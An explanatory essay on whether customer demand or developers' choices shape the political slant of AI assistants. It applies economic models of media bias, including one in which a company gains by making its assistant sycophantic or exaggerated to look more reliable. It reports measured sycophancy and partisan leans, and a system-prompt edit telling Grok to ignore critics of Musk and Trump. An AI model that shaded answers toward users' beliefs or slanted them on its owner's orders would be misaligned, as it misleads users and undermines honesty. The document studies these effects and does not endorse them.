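# Consumer demand as a driver of the values commercial AI models express

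## How an AI assistant gets its values, and who pays for it

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, which a company trains on a vast amount of text until it can plausibly continue almost any passage. The best-known assistants are ChatGPT from OpenAI, Gemini from Google, Claude from Anthropic and Grok from Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. People mostly use them to look things up and get work done. Some of their questions have no purely factual answer, and the assistants respond to these differently.

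In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, written for The Washington Post, Schaul (2026) asked several models about one such matter, the Citizens United ruling. In that 2010 decision, the US Supreme Court loosened restrictions on corporate spending in elections. OpenAI's model gave an answer in favor of overturning the ruling, while Google's model presented views on both sides.

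A company could have a commercial reason to sell either answer. A user who dislikes corporate money in politics may enjoy reading that the ruling was wrong and come back for more, while a company with customers in every party may prefer an answer that annoys none of them. But the motive may not be commercial. Google told the Post that it designs Gemini to favour no political ideology, which could be a principle as easily as a sales policy. OpenAI said that it builds ChatGPT to be objective by default and that it could not replicate the Post's findings, so by its own account it did not intend to offer the answer it was selling.

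A model's expressed values are the moral and political judgements, the tone, and the willingness to agree or object that show in its answers. The term does not imply that the model believes anything. Slant is a consistent tilt in what an answer selects or emphasises, toward one side or toward the reader's own view. An answer on Citizens United that gave four arguments against the ruling and a grudging one in favour would have a slant even if it avoided any verdict. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* calls this asymmetric coverage, and lists it with personal opinions and charged language as the usual forms of bias in the company's models.

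Sycophancy means moving an answer toward what the user already believes or wants to hear, further than the evidence warrants. A model that condemned a court ruling to Democrats and defended it to Republicans would be sycophantic, even though its answers might show no lean on average. If it condemned the ruling to everyone, it would be slanted but not sycophantic.

### Where values can enter

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text, much of it from the internet. Pretraining can change which views and associations a model is able to express and which it produces most readily. Companies choose what text to include, but they draw on largely the same sources. Ceren Budak, who studies technology and polarisation at the University of Michigan, told Schaul that the data tend to reflect the values of Western, educated, industrialised,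 rich and democratic people. The overlap may explain why Grok, which Musk promotes as "anti-woke", gave wholly left-leaning answers more often than wholly right-leaning ones in the Post's results. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* suggests that Grok learned from the same data as its rivals, or even from their outputs.

Developers next fine-tune the model by training it to imitate good replies to example questions. This can change its manner, its default stance on contested questions and which requests it declines.

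Developers then train the model on judgements about answers. Preference data record which of two or more answers people chose or rated higher, and some methods adjust the model directly on those comparisons. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring system grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score is called a reward signal, and it often comes from a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. This stage can strengthen any trait that raises the score, including traits that nobody wrote down as a goal. If the ratings come from customers, it is also the most direct way for their tastes to shape the model itself.

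How far those ratings can move a model's values depends on which answers the raters compare. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that the example answers set a model's values early, and that widely used preference data barely shift them afterwards, because the preferred and rejected answers in each pair usually express much the same values. When the researchers built artificial pairs that differed sharply in values, the same kind of training could override the values learned from the examples.

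Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a more tightly controlled test in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They took survey questions on which two groups of Americans disagree, such as Democrats and Republicans, and trained three small models on mixtures in which one group's view supplied anywhere from none to all of the answers. On questions covered in training, the models favored the majority view more often than the training answers did. When 70% of those answers came from one side, for example, a model would side with that group more than 70% of the time. Having the model reason before answering removed most of the excess. Further training on evenly balanced example answers removed the lean, but training on evenly balanced comparisons left it almost unchanged. The study used multiple-choice questions and models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the size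 of the effect may not carry over. If the direction does, a modest majority among the people who supply the data can become a large one in the product.

After training, a company can still steer the model with a system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before every conversation. A system prompt can change the topics, sources, length and tone of the model's answers at once, without retraining. In February 2025 an xAI employee added a line telling Grok to ignore sources that say Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation, and Grok briefly did. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed the employee for making the change without asking anyone (Fortune, 2025).

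Instructions with no political content can also affect the slant of a model's answers. Schaul told each model to write no more than 30 words at a ninth-grade level, and 80% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments. A replication on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, got a similar figure with the same instructions and 34% without them. The word limit also applied to the Citizens United answer and may explain some of its bluntness.

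Companies also set up the same model differently for different customers. In October 2026 the research studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 US races and told them not to hedge. It reached the models through the companies' APIs, which software developers use to build them into their own products. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok 4.7 picked the Republican 92% of the time. Those shares leave out refusals, which *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) puts at more than a fifth of each model's answers. Convovo says the ChatGPT and Grok apps declined to answer the same question.

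Memory and user settings come last, and they can change one person's answers without changing anyone else's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed this kind of customization in 2023 as the way to resolve disputes over bias. The company would make the default as neutral as it could and let users adjust the rest, since people mean different things by "neutral".

### Who pays, and who is counted

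Most users pay nothing. Ipsos (2026) and the research group Epoch AI surveyed 2,021 American adults in March 2026. In the previous week 31% had used ChatGPT, but only 4% paid for a subscription and another 3% had one through an employer or school. Free users still have commercial value because companies publicize how many they have, can learn from their behaviour, and can charge advertisers to reach them.

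Businesses buy assistants for their staff or pay for API access to build their own products, so the person using an assistant may not be the one paying for it. In the Ipsos survey, 10% of adults had Microsoft's Copilot through an employer or school, twice as many as paid for it themselves. Governments also buy assistants, and may attach political conditions. An executive order of July 2025 bars US federal agencies from contracting with companies whose chatbots display partisan bias (Michigan Public, 2025).

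ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in early November 2026, up 200 million in two months, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), which summarises an interview that OpenAI's Adam Fry gave to the newsletter Big Technology. SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reported that the Gemini app passed a billion users in August, but that monthly count includes people who opened the app only once in the month.

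*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that about half of US adults use chatbots and about a quarter use them daily. The first column of figures below comes from the same February survey of 5,119 people, as reported in *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (Pew Research Center, 2026), and the second comes from Ipsos. The last two are commercial estimates from Sensor Tower and Similarweb, reported in *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半* (林, 2026).

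| Assistant | US adults who ever use it, February 2026 | US adults who used it in the past week, March 2026 | Share of assistant apps, May 2026 | Share of visits to generative AI websites, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 44% | 31% | 46.4% | 55.7% |
| Gemini | 24% | 21% | 27.7% | 24.2% |
| Copilot | 17% | 11% | under 5% | no figure |
| Meta AI | 14% | 8% | under 5% | no figure |
| Grok | 8% | 5% | under 5% | no figure |
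| Claude | 6% | 3% | 10.3% | 11.5% |

The columns measure different things, which makes a large difference for Claude. Few American adults had tried it in February, yet by October it drew more than a tenth of web visits, up from 2.3% a year earlier. Either a small number of heavy users or growth between the two dates could explain this pattern. The web figures also exclude phone apps, so they miss much of Gemini's use on Android.

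People also don't always choose the assistant they use. Among people who had used Gemini in the past week, Ipsos found that 47% had seen an AI answer at the top of a Google search and 39% had gone to Gemini itself. Among Copilot users, 61% had encountered it inside another Microsoft product. People who do choose an assistant mostly do so for reasons other than politics. Gottfried and colleagues found that about four in ten American adults use chatbots to search for information and 38% of employed adults use them at work, while 13% of adults get news from them. Someone who picks an assistant for help with spreadsheets gets its political values too. A large market share is therefore weak evidence that customers like an assistant's values, though it suggests they can tolerate them.

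### Demand-side and supply-side causes

A feature of an assistant has a demand-side cause if it exists because customers reward it with use, ratings or money. It has a supply-side cause if it exists because the developer, its owner, its staff or a government wants it, whatever customers prefer. A government acts on the demand side when one of its agencies chooses between products as a customer, and on the supply side when it forbids certain answers. Some features have neither kind of cause, such as a bias that the model picks up from its pretraining text and that no customer asked for and no developer wanted.

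It is hard to tell whether a feature comes from consumer demand or from the developer's principles, because it usually fits both explanations. Users may like a warm tone and return for it, or the developer may think an assistant ought to be kind. A developer whose principles also attract users never has to find out which reason explains its choices. Gemini's tendency to give both sides is ambiguous in the same way. Andrew Hall, a Stanford researcher who worked on a survey of 10,000 Americans, told Schaul that people preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their own party. If that is right, Google's stated principle also makes Gemini more appealing to users.

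Grok complicates the puzzle because its owner's opinions are part of its advertising. *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* (Miller, 2026) describes screenshots Musk posted of four assistants answering whether America is on stolen land. ChatGPT and Claude answered yes, Gemini answered that the matter was complex, and Grok answered no. An xAI spokesperson then called Grok "the only non-woke AI in existence". This claim could be a conviction or a pitch to customers who share it, and asking the company will not settle which.

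Comparing the answers one company's assistant gives to customers with different tastes can provide better evidence. If the answers differ and nothing else has changed, the tastes are the likely cause. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) comes close to this design. Just before the 2026 midterms, 160 American ChatGPT users put the same election questions to their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. With memory on, the answers moved slightly toward the user's own party, by a tenth of a standard deviation. The audit shows that answers respond to the customer, but it leaves open whether commercial reward is the reason, since a model may echo the opinions in a user's history without anyone at OpenAI having learned that this is profitable.

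The reverse approach holds demand fixed and varies the maker. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports on six models from six developers, which wrote about 107 issues in Swedish politics. Across about 148,000 texts, five of the models usually landed near the middle of the Swedish spectrum, while the sixth, Grok, departed from the middle on migration, crime and gender. Since the Swedish public was the same for all six, the difference is some evidence that the maker matters. The evidence is weak because people who want a "non-woke" assistant may seek out Grok, so xAI may face different customers from Google in the same country. The agreement among the other five is even harder to interpret, since a shared market and shared training text would both produce it.

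Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* recounts how Grok's answer to one question changed overnight in July 2025. A user of Musk's social network X asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and Grok answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk apologised for an "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day, a new version of Grok answered the same question with "sub-replacement fertility rates". Grok's customers can hardly have changed their tastes overnight, so this is unusually clear evidence that the company, rather than consumer demand, drove the change in this one answer.

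## Economic models of why sellers tell customers what they already believe

Long before chatbots, economists asked whether newspapers' slant came from their readers or their owners. In their models of the news market, they assume the seller has one motive, work out what that seller would publish, and then examine how the result changes with more rivals or better-informed readers. One can look for the same changes in AI assistants.

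Most demand-side models assume either that readers enjoy hearing they are right, or that readers want only the truth but cannot directly tell which sources are good at finding it, and so put more trust in those that agree with them. Sellers profit from agreement in both cases, so demand can cause slant even when no customer wants it.

### Readers who enjoy agreement

Mullainathan and Shleifer's *The Market for News* (2005) models a newspaper that receives data d and publishes d + s, where s is the slant it adds. A newspaper can slant a story without saying anything false. In their example, unemployment rises from 6.1% to 6.3%. One newspaper runs the headline "Recession Fears Grow" over a picture of people queuing for benefits, and another runs "Turnaround in Sight" with a picture of a smiling stock-market strategist.

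A reader who believes that the true value is b, and who pays a price P for the paper, gets a utility of

u − χs² − φ(d + s − b)² − P

Here u is the value of reading the news before any annoyance. The term χs² is readers' dislike of spin, which even partisan readers feel when it is blatant, and χ sets how strong that dislike is. The term φ(d + s − b)² is the discomfort of reading something far from one's own belief, and φ sets how strong that discomfort is. Because both terms are squared, a little spin or distance from the reader's belief hardly matters, but a lot of either matters greatly.

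A paper with no rivals can charge readers everything the news is worth to them, so it earns most by making the news as pleasing as it can. For any given d, it should add slant until a little more would cost the reader as much in spin as it saved in discomfort. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives χs + φ(d + s − b) = 0, and therefore

s = φ(b − d) / (χ + φ)

Suppose that χ and φ are both 1, the data show 0 and the reader believes 2. The best slant is 1, so the newspaper publishes 1, halfway between the facts and the belief. The reader loses 1 to spin and 1 to discomfort, or 2 in total. The reader would lose 4 if the newspaper published the plain facts, all from discomfort, and also 4 if it agreed with the reader completely, all from spin. If φ were 0, the newspaper would publish the plain facts.

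If there are two papers and all readers share the same belief, a paper that cut its slant below 1 would please readers less and lose them to the other. The papers can therefore compete only on price, and they undercut each other until it reaches zero (the model has no printing costs), while the slant stays the same. Competition in this model lowers the price of what readers already want without changing the content. Readers who wanted plain facts would get them whether there was one paper or two.

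The result changes when readers are divided, for example when their beliefs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, with χ and φ still at 1. A single newspaper aims at the middle, using the formula above with 0 in place of b, and if beliefs are very far apart it gives up the readers at both ends. Two papers aim at −1.5 and 1.5, beyond any reader's belief, because similar papers have to compete on price, while papers that are far apart gain little from undercutting each other. In this example, each paper can charge a price equal to the distance between their aims. A paper that moves outward loses some readers in the middle, but the higher price more than makes up for them until the aims are 3 apart.

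The newspapers print reports that are less extreme than the positions they aim for, because the data still get half the weight. When the data are at 0, the right-hand newspaper publishes 0.75. That is within the range of readers' beliefs, but it is more slanted than the 0.5 that even the most right-wing reader would choose. A product can therefore be more slanted than its customers want, and Mullainathan and Shleifer warn against inferring an audience's beliefs from its newspaper.

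The result holds only if readers in the middle value news enough to keep buying a paper that doesn't suit them. When beliefs are too widely spread for that, the papers take less extreme positions, which may fall within the range of their readers' beliefs. The result also depends on price competition. A single owner of both papers would still give them different positions to suit different readers, but would have no reason to make them more extreme than the readers themselves.

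People can also want a slanted source even if they don't enjoy being agreed with. The survey *Media Bias in the Marketplace* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone, 2014) describes readers who face a decision and need a source to reduce many facts to one recommendation. Someone who would leave a secure job only for a very good offer is best served by an adviser who recommends leaving only when the case is strong. A bolder person would see that adviser as biased toward staying. This motive explains selective summaries but not false ones, because a falsehood makes the recommendation worse for everyone.

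### Readers who want the truth but cannot judge the source

In *Media Bias and Reputation*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005) drop the assumption that readers prefer news that agrees with them. Their readers want accuracy but are unsure which outlets are accurate. The survey by Gentzkow and colleagues gives a version of the argument with only two kinds of outlet. Excellent outlets always learn the truth and print it, while ordinary outlets have imperfect evidence and print whatever will make readers think they are excellent.

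Suppose readers think it 70% likely that a new tax will cost jobs, and an ordinary outlet's evidence is right 80% of the time. An excellent outlet will report job losses 70% of the time, as often as readers expect them. An honest ordinary outlet will report them only 62% of the time, because it misses real job losses more often than it reports false ones. A report that the tax won't cost jobs is therefore weak evidence that the outlet is ordinary. If half of all outlets are excellent, a reader should put the chance that this one is excellent at 53% after seeing the expected story and 44% after seeing the unexpected one.

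An ordinary outlet that understands this will not stay honest. To pass for excellent it has to report job losses 70% of the time, 8 points more than its evidence supports. Its evidence contradicts its readers 38% of the time, so it has to print the expected story in 8 out of every 38 of those cases, or 21%. In general, if readers give the expected answer a probability p and the outlet's evidence is right with probability a, the share of contrary findings it reverses is

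(2p − 1)(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + a(1 − p)]

This share rises as readers grow more certain and falls as the outlet's evidence improves. In the example, the outlet's accuracy drops from 80% to about 78%. The loss is small, but nobody gains from it. Readers get less accurate news, and they discount the outlet's agreement with them because they know why it agrees. The outlet would often do better if it could commit to reporting honestly, but readers cannot tell whether it has kept such a promise.

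In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, outlets distort their reports less when readers are more likely to learn the truth afterwards from independent evidence, and not at all when readers are certain to learn it. An outlet has little reason to shade a weather forecast, which readers can soon check, but it could shade a story about the effect of stimulus spending for years. Independently owned rivals also reduce distortion, because readers can compare their reports.

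### An AI company that wants to look accurate

AI companies advertise headline results, such as the share of graduate-level mathematics questions a model answers correctly, but these are weak evidence of how well it will handle a question on tax or diet. In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, Cheng and Reshidi (2026) model users who don't know whether an assistant is as reliable on their topic as advertised, and who abandon it once they are convinced that it isn't. The company in their model therefore wants every answer to look as if it came from an assistant as good as the one advertised, and it earns nothing from agreement itself.

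In this model, the assistant's answers are estimates, such as how much weight a diet takes off, rather than yes or no. The user starts with an expectation, and the assistant receives a noisy signal of how far the truth is from it. An honest estimate multiplies the signal by a number between 0 and 1, which is higher when the signal is more reliable. Cheng and Reshidi call this number the precision. Suppose the advertised precision is 0.9, the precision on this topic (the domain precision) is only 0.6, and the signal is 2 units above the user's expectation. An assistant as precise as advertised would give an answer 1.8 units above the expectation, but the actual assistant's honest answer is 1.2 units above it. An answer less than 1.2 units above the expectation is sycophantic, and a higher one is an exaggeration.

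If the user never checks answers, the company does best to exaggerate. Honest answers from a weaker model cluster near what users expect, so an answer far from expectations is a sign of quality. The company's best policy is to multiply every answer by the square root of 0.9/0.6, about 1.22, so that the assistant says 1.47 instead of 1.2. Its answers then vary exactly as much as the advertised model's. The assistant does not go as far as 1.8 because the weaker model's signals are noisier and so already vary more.

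Checking hurts the weaker model, since its answers tend to land further from the truth. Even if it answers honestly, each check lowers the user's log odds that the model is as good as advertised (the natural logarithm of the odds) by an average of

½(r − 1 − ln r), where r = (1 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.9) = 4

This comes to about 0.81. For a user who started at even odds, a fall of that size leaves a 31% chance that the model is as good as advertised. If users check every answer, the assistant can't avoid this fall by choosing a different answer, and moving away from its evidence makes each check more damaging. Some exaggeration still benefits the assistant, but the best stretch drops to about 1.04, and the assistant answers 1.25. Cheng and Reshidi prove that, as long as the rate of checking is constant, more checks reduce the exaggeration but never remove it.

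Users may instead accept an answer they expected and check one that surprises them. An answer near their expectation then often escapes the penalty of 0.81, so the company has a reason to move answers toward what users expect. With the precisions used here, Cheng and Reshidi's condition guarantees some sycophancy if the chance of a check is more than about 25 percentage points higher for surprising answers than for expected ones, and rises steeply enough between them. In their own example, with an advertised precision of 0.97 and a domain precision of 0.3, users never check an answer that matches their expectation and check very surprising ones a quarter of the time. The company's best policy is then sycophantic for about 85% of the model's assessments and exaggerates the rest, which are the most surprising.

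In Cheng and Reshidi's model, sycophancy also varies by topic. It spreads as the advertised precision rises, because a check then exposes more. It fades when the assistant is nearly as good on the topic as advertised. It also fades when the assistant knows almost nothing, because one that always stuck close to the user's view would be easy to tell from a good one. Improving a weak assistant on a topic could therefore make it more sycophantic before it became less so. Cheng and Reshidi cite a benchmark in which AI models gave in to a user's wrong answer more often on international law than on elementary mathematics. This is consistent with sycophancy varying by topic, but it doesn't test their explanation.

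The weakest part of the theory is its treatment of how users check answers. Cheng and Reshidi take users' checking habits as given, and they show that people who cared only about the size of an error should check surprising answers less, since bold answers are more likely to come from a good model. Checking surprising answers more makes sense when the stakes rise with the surprise, as they do for an employee whose boss will blame them only if the advice led them to depart from the usual course. The theory also assumes that a company chooses its policy in advance and that users know what it chose, and both are strong assumptions. But training could produce much the same policy without anyone choosing it, if the people who rate answers look harder at the surprising ones and mark down the errors they find. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) likewise links the sycophancy of a model's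 errors to how people evaluate its answers.

### Slant that the seller wants

In supply-side models, someone on the seller's side cares what the public believes. In the model by Gentzkow and colleagues, an owner values both the revenue from each reader and the number of readers who act as the owner would like. Slant increases with the strength of the owner's political preferences and decreases as revenue per reader rises. Even a strongly political owner with a monopoly avoids pure propaganda, because nobody would read it.

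Competition works very differently when readers want accuracy than when they enjoy agreement. A slanted outlet then loses all its readers to a rival that is slightly less slanted, and this undercutting continues until the slant is gone. The result holds even when both owners have the same politics.

The slant can also come from the staff of a company that cares only about profit. In *Persistent Media Bias* (2006), Baron assumes that journalists will work for less if they may slant their stories, which can help their careers. Readers grow sceptical and pay less for the paper, but the owner tolerates the slant as long as the savings on wages exceed the lost revenue. Baron finds that this kind of bias can survive competition. Slant can also come from governments. In *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand* (2005), Besley and Prat model how a government can influence the news without censorship, through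 a cosy relationship with the media, and which features of the market make that easier.

### What the models predict for assistants

Carried over to assistants, the models disagree about which answers will be slanted and about what will change them.

| Motive | Where slant should appear | What should reduce it | What more competition should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users enjoy agreement (Mullainathan and Shleifer) | Wherever users hold a view, and toward that view | A stronger dislike of spin among users | Nothing where users agree; push assistants apart where they differ |
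| Users trust sources that agree with them (Gentzkow and Shapiro) | Questions where users are confident and the truth is slow to emerge | Quick, clear feedback; a more accurate model | Reduce slant, if users compare answers |
| Users check surprises more (Cheng and Reshidi) | Answers in the range where checking rises with surprise, on topics where the model falls short of its advertising | Checking all answers equally, though the model then exaggerates | Not modelled |
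| The seller or a government wants it | Topics that the owner, staff or government care about, in the same direction for every user | More revenue at stake per user | Remove slant if users want accuracy, though slant that saves on wages may survive |

The direction of an assistant's slant is the easiest part to observe. If it leans the same way for every user, the slant is better explained by a supply-side cause or the training text than by a wish to please a divided public. Answers that shift toward each user's own party are consistent with all three demand-side accounts. ChatGPT's answers shifted this way slightly in the Algorithms+Elections Project's midterm audit.

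Telling those accounts apart requires an experiment, such as showing people an answer they agree with, having them rate it, and then revealing that it was wrong and having them rate it again. Their rating should fall sharply if they liked the answer because it seemed competent, but some of the liking should survive if they simply enjoy agreement. The form of the question also matters. An assistant with a reputation to protect should lean toward the answer the user expects when asked whether a policy worked, as in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model. It might overshoot when asked how large the effect was, because on Cheng and Reshidi's account boldness looks like skill when users check evenly.

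The reputation models fit moral questions poorly because they assume a fact that somebody could eventually discover. No later event will show a user that an assistant was wrong about abortion. Users who think such questions have a right answer may still judge an assistant's competence by whether it agrees with them, and no feedback will correct them. Pressure to agree with users could therefore be strongest on the questions that most reveal an assistant's values.

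### Where assistants differ from newspapers

Most people pay nothing for an assistant, which removes the motive that led newspapers in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model to slant their news further than their own readers' views. With no price to protect, a company that moves its assistant toward the middle wins users from its rival and loses none, as long as the users at the extremes stay. The survey by Gentzkow and colleagues covers one model in which selling readers' attention to advertisers narrows the gap between two newspapers in this way. In the survey's own model, which also has no subscription price, two outlets still move apart because a slanted product attracts people who would otherwise not bother with the news, but each goes only as far as its own audience likes. Free assistants should therefore go no further than their users' tastes, and an assistant more extreme than its users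 would need another explanation.

Assistants also do work that people can check, such as writing code and building spreadsheets. On Gentzkow and Shapiro's account, this feedback removes the reason to slant an answer toward what the user believes, so sycophancy should be rarer in such work than in political talk. Their account may not carry over to assistants' political answers, though, because a newspaper depends on its news to attract readers, while most people choose an assistant for other reasons. A company may gain or lose very little by what its model says about a court ruling. Demand would then have only a weak effect on political answers, and developers would be free to follow their own views or to keep whatever views the model picked up from its training text. For Cheng and Reshidi, a strong record on checkable tasks is also the kind of advertisement that makes flattery elsewhere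 more worthwhile.

A user can get a second opinion within a minute by putting the same question to another assistant or asking the first one to argue the other side. Mullainathan and Shleifer show why this might help. In their model, newspapers slant by leaving facts out, so someone who reads a left-wing and a right-wing paper recovers everything that either omitted. If both papers slant the same way, reading both is no better than reading the less slanted one. Most of the leading assistants leaned left in recent tests, so a user who compares two of them may still miss facts that both leave out.

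The largest difference between newspapers and AI assistants is that a newspaper prints the same words for all its readers, while an assistant can tailor its answer to each user, using what it remembers about them or what the wording of their question reveals. In the formula for the best slant, b then becomes a single person's belief, and one company can slant left for some users and right for others, even without competition.

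When an assistant tells a user what they already believe, nobody outside the conversation sees it. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, raise this problem for people who use the same assistant in different languages. They gave five models a political questionnaire in English, Spanish and French. On each scale, four or five of the ten pairs of models switched order when the language changed from English to one of the others. The researchers could not tell whether companies' choices, users' tastes or training data were responsible, but they note that users cannot complain about a difference they cannot see, or leave because of it.

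Personalisation would also remove the benefit of a second opinion. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, two newspapers choose the same slant when all their readers share one belief. A personalised assistant is in the same position because it tailors each answer to a single user. If two assistants both knew a user's views and catered to them, they would leave out the same facts, and the user would take their agreement as confirmation.

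## What newspapers and television show about audience demand and slant

Most economic models of slant can explain why a conservative town has a conservative newspaper. Readers may buy the paper because it agrees with them, a conservative owner may have bought a paper in a town he likes, or years of reading the paper may have made the town more conservative. To tell these explanations apart, researchers look for cases where audiences differ but the owner is the same, or where owners differ but the audience is the same.

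### Scoring newspapers by their phrases

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) ran the best-known test in *What Drives Media Slant?*, which covered 433 American daily newspapers with about three-quarters of the country's daily circulation. To measure slant without relying on anyone's idea of fair coverage, they compared the papers' language with that of Congress. In 2005, Republicans in Congress said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. Both names refer to the same tax, so a newspaper's choice between them is a small sign of which party it sounds like.

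Gentzkow and Shapiro searched the year's speeches for short phrases that one party used much more than the other, and kept the 1,000 most lopsided ones that were neither too rare nor too common in newspapers. For each phrase p, they fitted a straight line relating how heavily each member of Congress used it to George W. Bush's 2004 vote share in that member's constituency. The line has an intercept a and a slope b, and the slope is positive for Republican phrases and negative for Democratic ones. If f is the phrase's share of all the listed phrases in a newspaper, the paper's slant is

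y = Σ b(f − a) / Σ b²

with the sums running over all 1,000 phrases. The result estimates how Republican the newspaper's constituency would be if the newspaper were a member of Congress. The average paper scored 0.47.

The score is noisy. When Gentzkow and Shapiro applied it to members of Congress, its correlation with how their constituencies voted was 0.61, so only 37% of its variation (0.61 squared) reflected ideology. If the same is true of newspapers, 63% of the variation in their scores is noise. The score also compares papers only with one another, so it can't show which is closest to the truth.

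### The slant that sells the most copies

For 290 of the papers, Gentzkow and Shapiro also had circulation figures by zip code. They measured each zip code's politics by r, the Republican share of its residents' political donations. As in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, readers' dislike of a paper grows with the square of its distance from their own position. If S is the share of households that take the paper, then

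ln[S / (1 − S)] = u − γ(y − α − βr)²

where u covers everything else about the paper and the area, γ is the strength of the dislike, and α + βr is the slant that the area likes best. Multiplying out the square produces a term 2γβyr, which is positive if Republican areas have a stronger taste for right-leaning papers. The data showed this pattern even among zip codes within one city, where the same paper is on sale to everyone. The estimates imply that an area whose donors all gave to Democrats would like a slant of 0.42 best, and an area whose donors all gave to Republicans would prefer 0.48.

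Gentzkow and Shapiro assumed that every copy earns the same profit, so a newspaper's most profitable slant is the one that sells the most copies across all the zip codes it serves. The average newspaper's most profitable slant was 0.460, and its actual slant was 0.473. They estimated that a newspaper that moved one standard deviation (about 0.04) from its most profitable slant would lose 18% of its profit before fixed costs, though the margin of error is wide. If journalists across the country, or the party in power, had shifted all newspapers' slant in one direction, the gap between the actual and most profitable slants should have been larger.

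### Readers against owners

Where Bush's share of the vote was 10 points higher, newspapers scored about 0.015 further to the right. The relationship was just as strong among papers with the same owner. The New York Times Company, for example, owned papers in New York City, Sarasota, Florida, and Spartanburg, South Carolina. This comparison is the strongest part of the study because an owner's politics cannot easily explain why the slant of that owner's papers varies with their readers' politics.

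A newspaper's slant could also match its readers' politics because the paper shaped their views. To check, Gentzkow and Shapiro predicted each area's politics from the share of people who said in surveys between 1972 and 1998 that they attended church regularly, which a local paper is unlikely to have influenced much. Their estimate of how closely slant follows readers' politics hardly changed.

Within states, readers' politics explained 22% of the variation in measured slant and owners explained 4%, which was too little to distinguish from zero. Some of that variation is noise, which neither can explain. If noise makes up 63% of the variation within states too, readers account for roughly 60% of the rest and owners for about 10%. Papers with the same owner tended to have similar slants, but mostly because owners buy papers in similar places. Once Gentzkow and Shapiro allowed for state and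 local politics, the correlation between a paper's slant and that of its owner's other papers fell from 0.29 to 0.09.

Local reporters could produce the same pattern as local readers, since they often come from the same town. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore looked separately at stories from the papers' Washington bureaus, whose staff live far from the readers. These stories followed the politics of the home market about as closely as the rest of the paper did. But many papers have no Washington bureau, so this test is weaker than the others.

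An average over a year's news can also hide an owner's influence on a few subjects. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite research finding that newspapers covered the Telecommunications Act of 1996 more favorably when their parent companies stood to gain from it. Those companies had a lot of money at stake in an act that readers had little reason to care about.

### When the owner changes

One owner can have a large effect even if the average effect across many owners is small. Martin and McCrain (2019), in *Local News and National Politics*, studied the Sinclair Broadcast Group, a right-leaning company that owns local television stations across the United States. In September 2017 Sinclair bought 14 stations, 10 of which had their own news programmes. Martin and McCrain compared changes in the news at these stations with changes at rival stations in the same markets. Both served the same public, so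 a change in local taste should have affected both.

The stations Sinclair bought gave about three percentage points more of their coverage to national politics, an increase of about a quarter over the usual level, and about one and a half points less to local politics. Their language also moved to the right by roughly one standard deviation across stations, on a measure of slant adapted from Gentzkow and Shapiro's.

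The change did not measurably increase viewership. The stations Sinclair had recently bought lost about 600 households per programme relative to their rivals, or 2.5% of a typical audience. That loss is too small to distinguish from zero, but the data rule out a gain of more than about 700 households. Stations that Sinclair had owned for longer drew about 7,000 fewer households than their local competitors, though they may already have been less popular before Sinclair bought them.

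Sinclair's politics are only part of the explanation. A company with many stations saves money by making one national segment and showing it on all of them. Martin and McCrain found that Sinclair also increased coverage of the scandals around President Trump, which did not help its political side. It did not increase crime coverage, which might have helped conservatives but requires local reporters. The change therefore had a supply-side cause, but much of it may have been made to save money rather than to promote Sinclair's politics.

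Sinclair could save this money without losing many viewers because people also watch local news for the weather, sport and crime. Someone who dislikes the political segment may put up with it to see the forecast, much as someone who wants help with spreadsheets may put up with an assistant's politics.

The study covers one owner and about four months after the purchase. In *Media Consolidation*, Martin, Mastrorocco and Ornaghi (2026) extended the work to the country's three largest television groups and again found large effects on local coverage, but the direction depended on which group was buying. In an earlier version of the paper, Martin, Mastrorocco and colleagues (2025) reported that viewers hardly responded. At least in the short run, a new owner seems able to change coverage considerably without losing many viewers.

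### Channels that change their viewers

On national cable television, a match between a channel's politics and its viewers' politics is even harder to interpret, because the channel may have persuaded them. In *Bias in Cable News*, Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) used channel numbers to separate this persuasion from viewers' preference for channels they already agree with. People watch a channel more if it comes early in the list, and Fox News got its place on each local cable system largely by accident, depending on when the system had a free slot. Its position was unrelated to how the area had voted before Fox existed and to how much local satellite customers, who saw a different list, watched Fox.

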